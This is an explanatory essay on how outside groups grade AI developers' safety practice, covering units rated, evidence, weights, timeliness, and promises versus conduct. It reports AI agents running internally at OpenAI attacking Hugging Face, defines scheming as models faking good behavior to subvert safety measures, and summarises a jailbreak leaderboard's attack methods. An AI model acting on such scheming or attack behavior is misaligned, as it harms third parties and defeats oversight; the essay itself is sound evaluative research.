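# Methodological choices in rating AI developers' safety practice

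## Who rates AI developers, and the decisions behind a score

Several outside groups publish scores or letter grades for how carefully AI companies build, test, release and govern their systems. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that build AI models among the most capable available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The raters are nonprofits, university researchers and, in one case, an individual with a website. They cannot compel companies to disclose anything, so they rely on what companies publish or agree to tell them.

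Before scoring a company, a rater has to decide what to rate, what counts as evidence, who judges it and how to combine the results. Different choices can produce different rankings. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared their results with two other ratings and found that two companies had swapped places. They attribute the difference to having graded only written commitments, while the other ratings also covered things like research output.

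### What companies publish, and why outsiders grade it

Raters get much of their information from two kinds of document that the companies write themselves. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Ideally, a framework is built around an if-then rule. The company names a warning sign, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the level of protection it must have in place once that sign appears. If it can't provide that protection, a strict framework requires it to stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

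According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research group METR, companies began to publish these policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by the time of the survey.

A company publishes a system card, also called a model card, when it releases a model. The card describes the company's tests of that model and the model's limits and safeguards, whereas the framework covers models the company may not have built yet.

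One problem is that each company writes its own safety framework, decides whether it has met it and chooses what to report. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), which independent experts wrote to inform policymakers, warns that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed". Governments have also started to rely on these frameworks. California's SB-53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so people outside the company have good reason to read the wording closely.

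Stelling and colleagues give further reasons for grading in public. One company's concrete commitment is evidence against a competitor's claim that the same commitment is impractical. Public grades also help regulators and investors compare companies. A company that worries about its reputation, perhaps because it is trying to hire researchers, may improve its practices to score better.

The evidence for that last mechanism is mixed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports on three editions of a score for corporate openness. Between the first and second editions, the average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. In the third edition the average fell to about 41, but the researchers had made several questions harder, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Companies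 also became less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Public scoring seems able to get companies to disclose more, as long as they are willing to take part.

Stelling and colleagues concede that public assessment may also encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

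Rating a company is different from testing a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts that researchers run on a model to score its answers. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, for example, covers areas including fairness and resistance to harmful behavior. The results describe a product, but they don't show whether the company would delay a launch over a bad result or who can overrule its safety staff. Wan and colleagues argue that measurement in AI has concentrated on the technology, although companies make the core decisions about it. A rater can still use benchmark results as one kind of evidence about a company.

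### The four ratings

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the widest range of safety practice. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its web page for the index lists four editions, beginning in November 2024. The latest, from July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators, the individual items on which raters assess a company. The indicators fall into six domains, each graded separately: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (readiness for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts grade the companies from A+ to F, and the overall grade also comes with a number.

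FLI also campaigns for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and has long done so, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted when reporting the grades. The outside panel does the grading instead of FLI's staff, but FLI chooses the panel and the indicators, and those choices reflect its outlook. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether the company filled in FLI's own survey.

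Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rate something much narrower. They read only the safety frameworks of twelve companies and scored each one against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They report percentages overall and for four dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. They also publish each company's score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with the reasoning and relevant quotations, so readers can find exactly where they disagree. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies, which is a possible conflict of interest.

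AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who describes himself as worried that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A July 2025 copy of the site (AI Lab Watch, 2025) has percentage scores for seven companies in seven categories, including misuse prevention, security, planning and "scheming risk prevention", meaning preparation for models that fake good behavior and subvert safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". In his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he said he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Another commenter asked what a score of 100% or 37% meant, which is a fair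 question about any rating. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT. The index is included here with the caveat that it rates disclosure, not safety. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators, which range from training data and water use to risk thresholds and whistleblower protection. A company earns one point for each indicator by making the information public. In 2024, several companies improved their disclosure partly by clarifying that they used no human labor to create training data. As with SaferAI, there is a tie to declare, because Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a role at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized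 the scores.

### From one fact to a grade

OpenAI's treatment in the latest FLI index illustrates what a rater does with a fact about a company, such as that outside experts tested its new model before release.

The first decision is what to rate, which could be a corporate group, a laboratory, a single model or a document. The Future of Life Institute rates companies, but for risk assessment it looks at how each company handled its current flagship model. A test of OpenAI's flagship model therefore counts towards the grade of the whole company.

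Next the rater needs an indicator that covers the fact. One of the six indicators in FLI's risk assessment domain, "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing", measures whether independent, unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to a model before its public release. Without this indicator, the tests would not have counted toward OpenAI's score, however good they were.

Raters also decide what evidence to accept. FLI accepts public documents such as system cards, credible journalism and companies' answers to its survey, all up to a cut-off date of June 3, 2026. The evidence on OpenAI was mixed. The company had worked with diverse outside testers. It had also offered them financial compensation, which bears on their independence, and it disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", meaning that OpenAI's own staff were already using the model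 widely before the outside testers had finished.

A rater could score this record well because the tests took place and OpenAI was open about their timing, or poorly because the tests came late and the testers took the company's money. FLI leaves that judgment to its reviewers, who give one letter grade for the whole domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. External testing gets no separate score. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment was C+.

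The last two steps in a rating are combining the scores and reporting the result. FLI averages the six domain scores into a composite score and converts it to a letter grade. OpenAI's composite was 2.28, which is 0.02 below the value of a C+ (2.3) and well above that of a C (2.0). The results table gives OpenAI a C, with an arrow marking a fall from the previous edition's C+, but the text directly above the table gives it a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would produce a C+ and no change from the previous edition, while requiring a company to reach 2.3 would produce a C and a decline. The C is probably the intended grade, because the other grades in the table fit the stricter rule. For example, a 2.66 is listed as a C+ even though it is closer to a B- (2.7).

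All four ratings combine their parts in the same basic way:

$$S = \sum_{d} w_d \, s_d$$

Here $S$ is the overall score, $s_d$ is the company's score in domain $d$, and $w_d$ is the weight of that domain, with the weights adding up to 1. FLI gives each of its six domains a weight of 1/6, and SaferAI gives each of its four a weight of 1/4. AI Lab Watch's weights ranged from 6% for planning to 27% for risk assessment, so a ten-point gain raised the total by 0.6 points in planning and by 2.7 points in risk assessment. The Transparency Index has no explicit weights, but it gives one point per indicator, so its three domains, with 34, 30 and 36 indicators, have implicit weights of 34%, 30% and 36%.

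Each part of the formula depends on a different decision. The choice of unit and indicators determines which domains are in the sum, and any domain left out has a weight of zero. The Future of Life Institute, for example, does not assess companies' investment in cybersecurity to protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, gave preparation for extreme security 12% of the total. The domain score $s_d$ depends on most of the other choices: whether promises count or only conduct, which evidence the rater admits, how the rater treats a company's silence, who judges, and against what standard. The weights and the scale that converts $S$ into a letter or a percentage are separate decisions.

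The formula also shows that a single fact usually has little effect on the composite score. If FLI's reviewers had weighted the six risk assessment indicators equally, which they were free not to do, and had graded OpenAI's external testing one full letter higher, the domain score would have risen by 1/6 of a point and the composite by 1/36, or about 0.03. That small change would still have raised OpenAI from 2.28 to 2.31, which is a C+ under either rounding rule.

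The other ratings treat the same fact differently. The Transparency Index awards one point in a hundred if OpenAI discloses which outside parties evaluated the model before release, whatever the testers found. To earn the point, OpenAI still has to answer a written question clearly enough. On another topic, a question in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists seven ways of acquiring training data, and the comment on OpenAI's answer is that it describes some methods but leaves the exact ones unclear. SaferAI gives no credit for the tests themselves and would count only a commitment in OpenAI's framework to let outsiders evaluate its models.

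The table sets out how the four ratings handle each decision, going by their most recent published methods.

| Decision | FLI AI Safety Index | SaferAI ratings | AI Lab Watch | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated unit | Company, partly through its flagship model | Safety framework | Company | Company's disclosures, many about its flagship model |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 7 | 13 |
| Timing | Four editions since November 2024, about two a year | First version in 2024; site updated July 2026 | Running updates until September 2025 | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 |
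| Promises or conduct | Both, depending on the domain | Promises | Mostly conduct, with some planning | Disclosure of either |
| Evidence | Public documents, benchmarks, journalism, company survey | Text of the framework | Public information | Reports by companies; for six companies, the team's own search |
| Silence | Each reviewer decides | 0% if the framework omits the item | No credit for work that stays private | No point |
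| Judges | Seven outside experts | Two staff researchers score, two more review | Zach Stein-Perlman | Academic team, after exchanges with companies |
| Standard | Absolute grading scale | Absolute, modeled on other high-risk industries | Absolute: a list of actions companies should take | Absolute: a written test for each indicator |
| Weights | Six equal domains; reviewers' discretion inside each | Four equal dimensions; fixed weights inside each | Author's weights, 6% to 27% | One point per indicator |
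| Scale | A+ to F (4.3 to 0) | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100 points |
| Unlike developers | Same indicators, with notes on Chinese law for reviewers | Same criteria, some with alternative routes to credit | Same categories for all | Same indicators; results broken down by type of company afterwards |

The ratings in these columns are not fully independent. For its safety frameworks domain, Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's set of indicators and some evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel does the scoring. For existential safety, it builds on Stein-Perlman's tracking of published safety research, which it had to extend to newer work and to companies he did not cover. Two of these ratings may therefore agree about a company partly because they are based on the same evidence.

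## What is rated, and how often

OpenAI lobbies governments, publishes a safety framework and makes several models, including some that only its own staff use before release. A rater that grades OpenAI has to decide which of these it is grading. Whatever receives the score is called the rated unit, and every choice leaves something out.

| Rated unit | Example | What a rating of it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
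| Corporate group | Google, SpaceX | Differences between the AI laboratory and the rest of the business |
| Laboratory | Google DeepMind, xAI | Decisions the parent company makes, such as lobbying and budgets |
| Model family | Gemini, Grok | Differences between versions |
| Single model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The company's other models and how the company makes decisions |
| Version of a document | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Later versions, and whether the company follows the text |

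In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for judging the whole company. They propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check AI developers, and they warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws conclusions about its overall risk. A company whose model refuses every dangerous request can still pose a serious risk if thieves can copy the model or if nobody at the company has the authority to delay a launch. The argument is convincing, but it assumes that the company's boundaries are clear.

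### Laboratories inside larger companies

The Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory, rather than its owner Google, but its evidence covers both. Google DeepMind's entry in the index includes statements by Google's chief executive and notes that a trade association Google belongs to opposed an AI safety bill in Illinois. Reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory and regularly discusses extreme risks, with Google's political behavior, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".

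A grade for the laboratory alone would leave out some of the people who matter most, because Google sells the models and FLI found it unclear whether any internal body can halt a deployment without the agreement of Google DeepMind's executives. Counting Google's conduct may still seem unfair to the laboratory, whose researchers probably have no say in Google's lobbying.

The choice could also change the result. Google DeepMind earned a B- for information sharing, the domain that includes lobbying, and its composite score was 2.01, just above the 2.0 that corresponds to a C. If reviewers had judged Google as a whole and marked that domain one full letter lower, the composite would have fallen to 1.84, a C-. If they had ignored Google's lobbying and marked the domain one letter higher, the composite would have risen to 2.18, still a C.

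A sensible rule is to assign each indicator to the entity that controls the practice it measures. Google DeepMind would be rated on its research and testing, and Google on its lobbying. The rater should name the responsible entity next to the evidence so that readers can see whose conduct produced the grade.

xAI is a harder case, because its ownership changed between two editions of the index. In February 2026 Elon Musk combined it with his rocket company SpaceX, as Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, reported. The business he merged was already wider than a laboratory, since xAI's holding company also owned the social network X, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). On July 7, the day FLI published a grade for "xAI", Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported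 the company's new name. In October Musk announced another one, SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

Rating all of SpaceX on AI safety would make little sense when so much of its business is rockets and satellites, but rating xAI as if the merger had not happened is also a problem. xAI fell from a D to an F since the previous edition of FLI's results, but the two grades compare a separate company with a division of a much larger one. The decline may well be real, since reviewers had plenty to criticize, including reports that people used xAI's chatbot to create sexual images of minors. Still, a rater should note the merger alongside the trend and say whether the governance grade now refers to xAI's managers or to SpaceX's board.

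Raters face a similar problem in deciding when individuals speak for their companies. FLI counts individuals' endorsements of the October 2025 superintelligence statement. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai signed it, as did six current Anthropic employees, none of them in its corporate leadership. FLI records both facts and leaves the reviewers to decide how far each signature reflects the company's position. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped found a political group that opposes what it considers burdensome AI regulation, while OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such group. It seems reasonable to count a chief executive's public position as the company's, and to give much less weight to the signatures of a few employees.

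### Flagships, other models and internal use

FLI judges a company's risk assessment by its flagship model. This is a reasonable shortcut because the most capable model can usually do the most damage, but it can overrate a company that saves its best work for the flagship.

Suppose a company sells five models and brings in outside testers for only one, the flagship. On a yes-or-no indicator for outside testing, the company scores 100% if the rater looks at the flagship, 20% if the rater averages over all five models and 0% if the rater goes by the worst. Going by the worst makes some sense, since an attacker can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards. But it would lower a company's score for not testing a small model that couldn't help anyone build a weapon. A better rule would cover every model above some level of capability, although the rater would then need evidence about each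 one.

Raters sometimes mix evidence from different models without meaning to. FLI's evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro comes partly from a report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, even though Google's tests found that the newer model had stronger cyber capabilities. For the Chinese company DeepSeek, FLI's evidence on risk assessment is about V4 and its evidence on information sharing is about V3.2, so the company's composite score combines grades for two models.

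A single model can change between testing and release. FLI checks for this, and reports that Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations but described the changes publicly.

The biggest gap in coverage is models that companies use internally before release. FLI's indicator for dangerous capability tests covers only external deployments, because companies disclose too little about internal ones. Another indicator covers whether companies monitor and control models during internal use, and FLI's survey has three questions about internal deployment. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. A rater that assessed models only from public release would miss the period when OpenAI's staff were already using its model and the outside testers hadn't finished.

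### Ratings of models

Two ratings from 2026 assess models rather than companies, which avoids the question of where a company ends. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July. The leaderboard measures how hard it is to jailbreak a model, meaning to trick it into answering a harmful request it would normally refuse.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for attacks, including role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The researchers tried the attacks on requests for help in five areas: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons. To save money, they tried every attack on a small sample first and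 used the full set of 360 requests only for the attacks that did well. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers estimated that finding one would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the attacks the tester designed. If one exists, finding it this way would probably cost more than $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement.

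The differences between products are striking, but they cover only a small part of a company's safety practice. The researchers sent chat requests and scored the replies. They did not run the models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, or try attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They also did not examine whether the company had looked for dangerous capabilities, how it protects the model from theft or who can stop a release. FAR.AI itself says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

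The two kinds of rating can diverge widely, as they did for Google DeepMind. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model FLI used as the company's flagship, and found it far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. FLI's panel gave all three companies a C+ for risk assessment. Both results can be right, because this grade concerns how thoroughly a company assesses risks, and a company can do that well and still release a model with weak safeguards.

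A clear advantage of model ratings is that they can show changes between versions. Using attacks it designed, the tester found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more. A single score for the Grok family would hide both the improvement and the decline.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the other model-level rating, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on December 1. The index combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. Refusing harmful requests counts for more in the score than answering harmless ones. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the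 right answer depends more on judgment or context.

The unit rated varies even within this index. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the companies' own services, so any filters a company adds can raise its score. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This realistically imitates an attacker, who would be unlikely to install a filter. But it means the index scores some companies' models with their safeguards and other companies' models alone. A developer that runs good filters on its own hosted version of an open-weight model gets no credit for them.

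Both ratings are most useful as evidence within a company rating, where raters can use them to test whether the company's procedures led to a model that resists misuse. An investor or regulator could not judge from either one whether a company is well run.

### How old the evidence is

A grade also has a date, and usually two. FLI published its latest grades on July 7, 2026, 34 days after its cut-off date for evidence, June 3. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) describes the ranking as semiannual, so the next edition should come about 183 days after the last. If $L$ is the delay before publication and $T$ is the gap between editions, the time since the evidence closed ranges from $L$ to $L + T$. For readers who arrive at a steady rate, the average is:

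$$\bar{A} = L + \frac{T}{2} = 34 + \frac{183}{2} \approx 125 \text{ days}$$

In the worst case, a reader looks up a grade just before the next edition, 217 days after the evidence cut-off. The typical reader may see more recent evidence than the average suggests, because more people probably read the index in its first week, when the press covers it. But much of the evidence was already old on the cut-off date. FLI's source for xAI's safety tests was a model card from November 2025, almost eight months old when the grades came out.

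Each extra day between editions adds half a day to the average, while each extra day of delay adds a full day. FLI could therefore lower the average as much by publishing two weeks sooner after its cut-off date as by bringing its editions four weeks closer together. With yearly editions and the same delay, the average would rise to about 217 days and the maximum to 399. The second and third editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index were 19 months apart, which at FLI's delay would mean an average of about 320 days and a maximum of about 610.

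This matters more when companies change quickly, as AI companies do. FLI graded OpenAI on GPT-5.5. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, two days after FLI published its index. By July 21, Meta and xAI also had newer models than the ones FLI had graded. Anthropic had replaced its graded model, Claude Opus 4.7, before the index came out.

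A more serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had just added an indicator for major safety incidents, but the cut-off date for evidence had already passed. On December 2, FLI's home page still featured the Summer 2026 edition, whose evidence cut-off was 182 days earlier and whose grade for OpenAI therefore did not reflect the attack.

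If reviewers had lowered OpenAI's grade for current harms by a full letter because of the attack, its composite would have dropped from 2.28 to 2.11, still a C. The attack also bears on how well OpenAI controls models during internal use, which FLI covers under existential safety. Lowering that grade by a full letter as well would have brought the composite to 1.95, just short of the 2.0 that a C requires under the stricter rounding rule. The omission probably mattered less for the overall grade than for readers who wanted to know how well OpenAI controls its own agents.

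A rating of a document goes out of date when the company replaces the document. In the 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework scored 34%, the highest of the twelve. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which weakened its commitment to pause development. The 34% remained valid for the older text but no longer described Anthropic's policy. FLI's panel graded Anthropic after the change, so its B- for safety frameworks and the 34% apply to different documents. SaferAI and other raters of frameworks can prevent this confusion by putting a version number next to every score and marking the score as outdated once the company replaces the text.

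### Fixed editions or continuous updates

One remedy is to update scores whenever something important happens. FAR.AI plans to add new models to its leaderboard as companies release them, which is practical because software does most of the scoring. FLI's process is slower because each edition needs 54 domain grades (nine companies in six domains), and each grade is an average of reviewers' judgments.

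Continuous updating can also make comparisons less fair, because companies end up with scores from different dates. Timm and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13. A gap of two weeks hardly matters, but one of six months would. The rater may also react to a scandal before anyone has established what happened. Finally, scores stay current only while someone keeps doing the work, and AI Lab Watch's have gone out of date since Stein-Perlman stopped updating them.

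Fixed editions give every company the same deadline and give reviewers time to weigh the evidence, but companies can plan around a predictable deadline. FLI emailed its survey on April 20, more than six weeks before the cutoff for evidence. A company that wanted a better grade could have published a new policy in May and held back bad news until mid-June.

Brundage and colleagues would combine the two approaches. They warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds. Auditors would regularly review in depth what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor what can change overnight, such as how a model behaves for customers.

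Raters without inside access could adopt much of this. FLI could keep its twice-yearly grades and, after an event like the Hugging Face attack, regrade one company in one domain instead of redoing all 54 domain grades. Artificial Analysis handles record-keeping simply, by preserving the original results in its launch article and showing the current ones on a separate leaderboard.

### When the indicators change

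New risks can also make a rater's questions outdated. FLI's latest edition keeps 35 indicators from the previous one and adds two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. An earlier edition had 33, according to Stelling and colleagues. FLI says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company's progress. For this edition, it also revised its survey to ask about companies' financial and governance ties to their outside evaluators.

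The case for adding the two indicators is strong. Several leading companies had dropped their bans on military use since 2024, and lawsuits over deaths connected to chatbots had multiplied. An index of current harms without either indicator would have seemed outdated.

The cost is that a company's grade can now change even if its conduct doesn't. Both additions went into the current harms domain, which grew from seven indicators to nine. Reviewers choose their own weights, but equal weights give a sense of the effect. If a company averages $s$ on the seven old indicators and $n$ on the two new ones, its domain score changes by:

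$$\frac{7s + 2n}{9} - s = \frac{2(n - s)}{9}$$

The domain makes up a sixth of the composite, so the composite changes by $(n - s)/27$. OpenAI's composite was 0.02 short of a C+. On these assumptions, the new indicators would explain the whole shortfall if OpenAI scored 0.54 points lower on them than on the old ones, about half a letter grade. Reviewers criticized OpenAI over alleged cases of self-harm and wrongful death. The new indicators may therefore have lowered its grade from a C+ to a C without any change in its behavior, but the panel also gained a member between editions, and OpenAI's behavior may have changed.

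Nobody can settle the question from the published grades, because FLI's reviewers grade whole domains, not individual indicators. SaferAI scores every criterion, so it could easily separate the two effects by recalculating a company's total without the new criteria. FLI would have to ask its reviewers for two grades in any domain that gains an indicator, one with it and one without.

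## Grading what a company promises and what it does

Suppose a company promises that outsiders will test every model before release. A rater could grade the promise, or check whether the company has a testing program, whether outsiders tested the latest model, or whether anyone has since used the model to do harm. A company can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so a rater has to know which of them each indicator covers.

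FLI's index has indicators for written commitments, processes, acts and outcomes. A written commitment is what the company says it will do. A process is an arrangement already in place, such as a hotline or a monitoring system. An act is something the company did on a particular occasion, and it may keep or break a commitment. An outcome is what happened in the world, or how the model behaves when somebody tries to misuse it.

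| Object of the grade | Examples from FLI's index | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Risk treatment; quality of the whistleblowing policy; signing the Seoul summit's safety commitments | The text of a policy, or a signature |
| Process in place | Bug bounties; company structure | An open reward program; a legal charter |
| Act | External testing before release; trials of how far a model helps people do harm; whistleblowing track record | A test report on one model; the treatment of an employee who complained |
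| Outcome | Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark; major safety incidents | Benchmark scores; injuries and lawsuits |

A single indicator can mix promises with practices. One of FLI's indicators covers how companies monitor their own models during internal use. Anthropic's evidence is mostly a promise to log and analyze all critical development work once its models reach a certain capability. OpenAI's includes a system that already reviews what its internal coding agents do. A reviewer who gives both companies the same credit treats a plan as equal to a working system. A working system doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face days later from Hugging Face.

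### The case for grading policy

One argument for grading written policy is that it makes companies comparable. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. For the 2025 edition, Stelling and colleagues read only the safety frameworks, and they give three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more than small ones, which could inflate their scores. And system cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

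Their example of the first problem is open-ended red-teaming, a practice Anthropic described in 2022 in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. If the current framework doesn't mention it, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still does it or dropped it after an experiment.

One objection to comparing texts is that it partly measures how well companies write. Stelling and colleagues concede that their criteria can be used to check whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. A company could earn a high mark for defining a danger threshold, even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI.

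The researchers' scoring scale makes it harder to distinguish what a company promises from what it does. A score of 90% on a criterion means that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", although the researchers looked only at the framework and have no direct evidence of implementation. It would be clearer to describe every step of the scale in terms of the commitment.

A company that has written down what it will do if a test goes badly also has less room to explain away a bad result in the week of a launch. This is why Stelling and colleagues give lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for "will". Google DeepMind's framework relies heavily on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which helps to explain its score of 20%. For some criteria, a framework can earn credit by providing for outside audits instead, because an auditor can check what a company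 does even if the company has promised little.

Grading a company on its safety policy is weak evidence of its practice because the company wrote the policy and can usually rewrite it. Until governments began to put safety frameworks into law, a company that ignored its own policy risked little more than its reputation.

The remaining argument, that firm promises make breaches visible, applies only to some promises. If a company says it will publish test results with every model, anyone can notice when they're missing. But if it promises to protect a model from theft, outsiders might learn of a lapse only after the model is stolen, if then.

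### The case for grading conduct

The case for grading conduct starts from the premise that a framework prevents harm only if it changes what the company does. Stronger testing reduces risk whether or not the company promised it.

Outsiders may not be able to see enough of a company's conduct to grade it. Companies decide what to report, and FLI says it can't verify their individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Journalists and courts fill some of the gaps, but what they report is often still in dispute. FLI's evidence on Google includes a sales employee's claim to a London tribunal that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. Google denied it, and a judge later dismissed all of her claims. A rater who had lowered Google's grade when the claim was first reported would have had to reverse the decision.

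Grading conduct also assumes that past behavior is a guide to future behavior, which is sometimes wrong because managers leave and companies reform. For whistleblowing, FLI tells reviewers to give evidence from the last 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies get credit for improving. Some rule like this seems necessary, although there is no particular reason to choose 24 months over 12 or 36.

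Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a serious accident, or years without one, may not reflect how careful a company is. Benchmarks reduce the role of luck, but they cover only harms that somebody has thought to test for.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that grading only a company's documents can lead to two errors. They may underrate a company that has good practices but documents them poorly, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but doesn't keep them. They respond to the first concern that their criteria cover practices they think companies ought to document publicly, so a low score still means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to hold the company to its word, but less so for one who wants to know how dangerous the company is. They can only point to independent audits and legal penalties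 in response to the second.

### Evidence of a gap

When FLI released its previous edition, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributed the gap between what companies promised and what they did mainly to the uneven depth and quality of the measures they had put in place. Individual cases show this gap more clearly.

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues count this as a failure to keep a promise, since xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Their method leaves xAI's score of 16% unaffected, because the score describes the text.

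By FLI's dates, xAI had published only a draft framework when it released Grok 4, and the formal version came out in August, so on a strict reading xAI broke only a draft. The changes to that draft are at least as worrying as the missing card. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final version, a month later, left those thresholds out.

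Whistleblowing allows a cleaner comparison because FLI assesses both the policy and the record. It scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, and the contrast was sharpest at Meta. Meta earned a 10 for prohibiting retaliation, but it enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, after she published a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and each breach could cost her $50,000. The case gives Meta's engineers reason to be nervous about raising safety concerns, though it isn't direct evidence of how Meta would treat them.

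The policy scores did include a warning sign, Meta's 0 on whether non-disparagement agreements make an exception for safety concerns. But Meta's overall score is the average of five category averages, and this item is one of seven in its category, so it counts for only 1/35 of the total. Full marks on it would have raised Meta from 4.7 to 5.0. Meta also scored an 8 for provisions specific to AI, even though it told FLI that it was still developing its protocol for reports about AI risks. Some of that 8 may reflect a promise to write a policy.

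In 2023, fifteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the request of the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to compare what companies promised with what they did. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and two researchers independently scored each of the sixteen companies on every indicator. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had deliberately published by the end of 2024.

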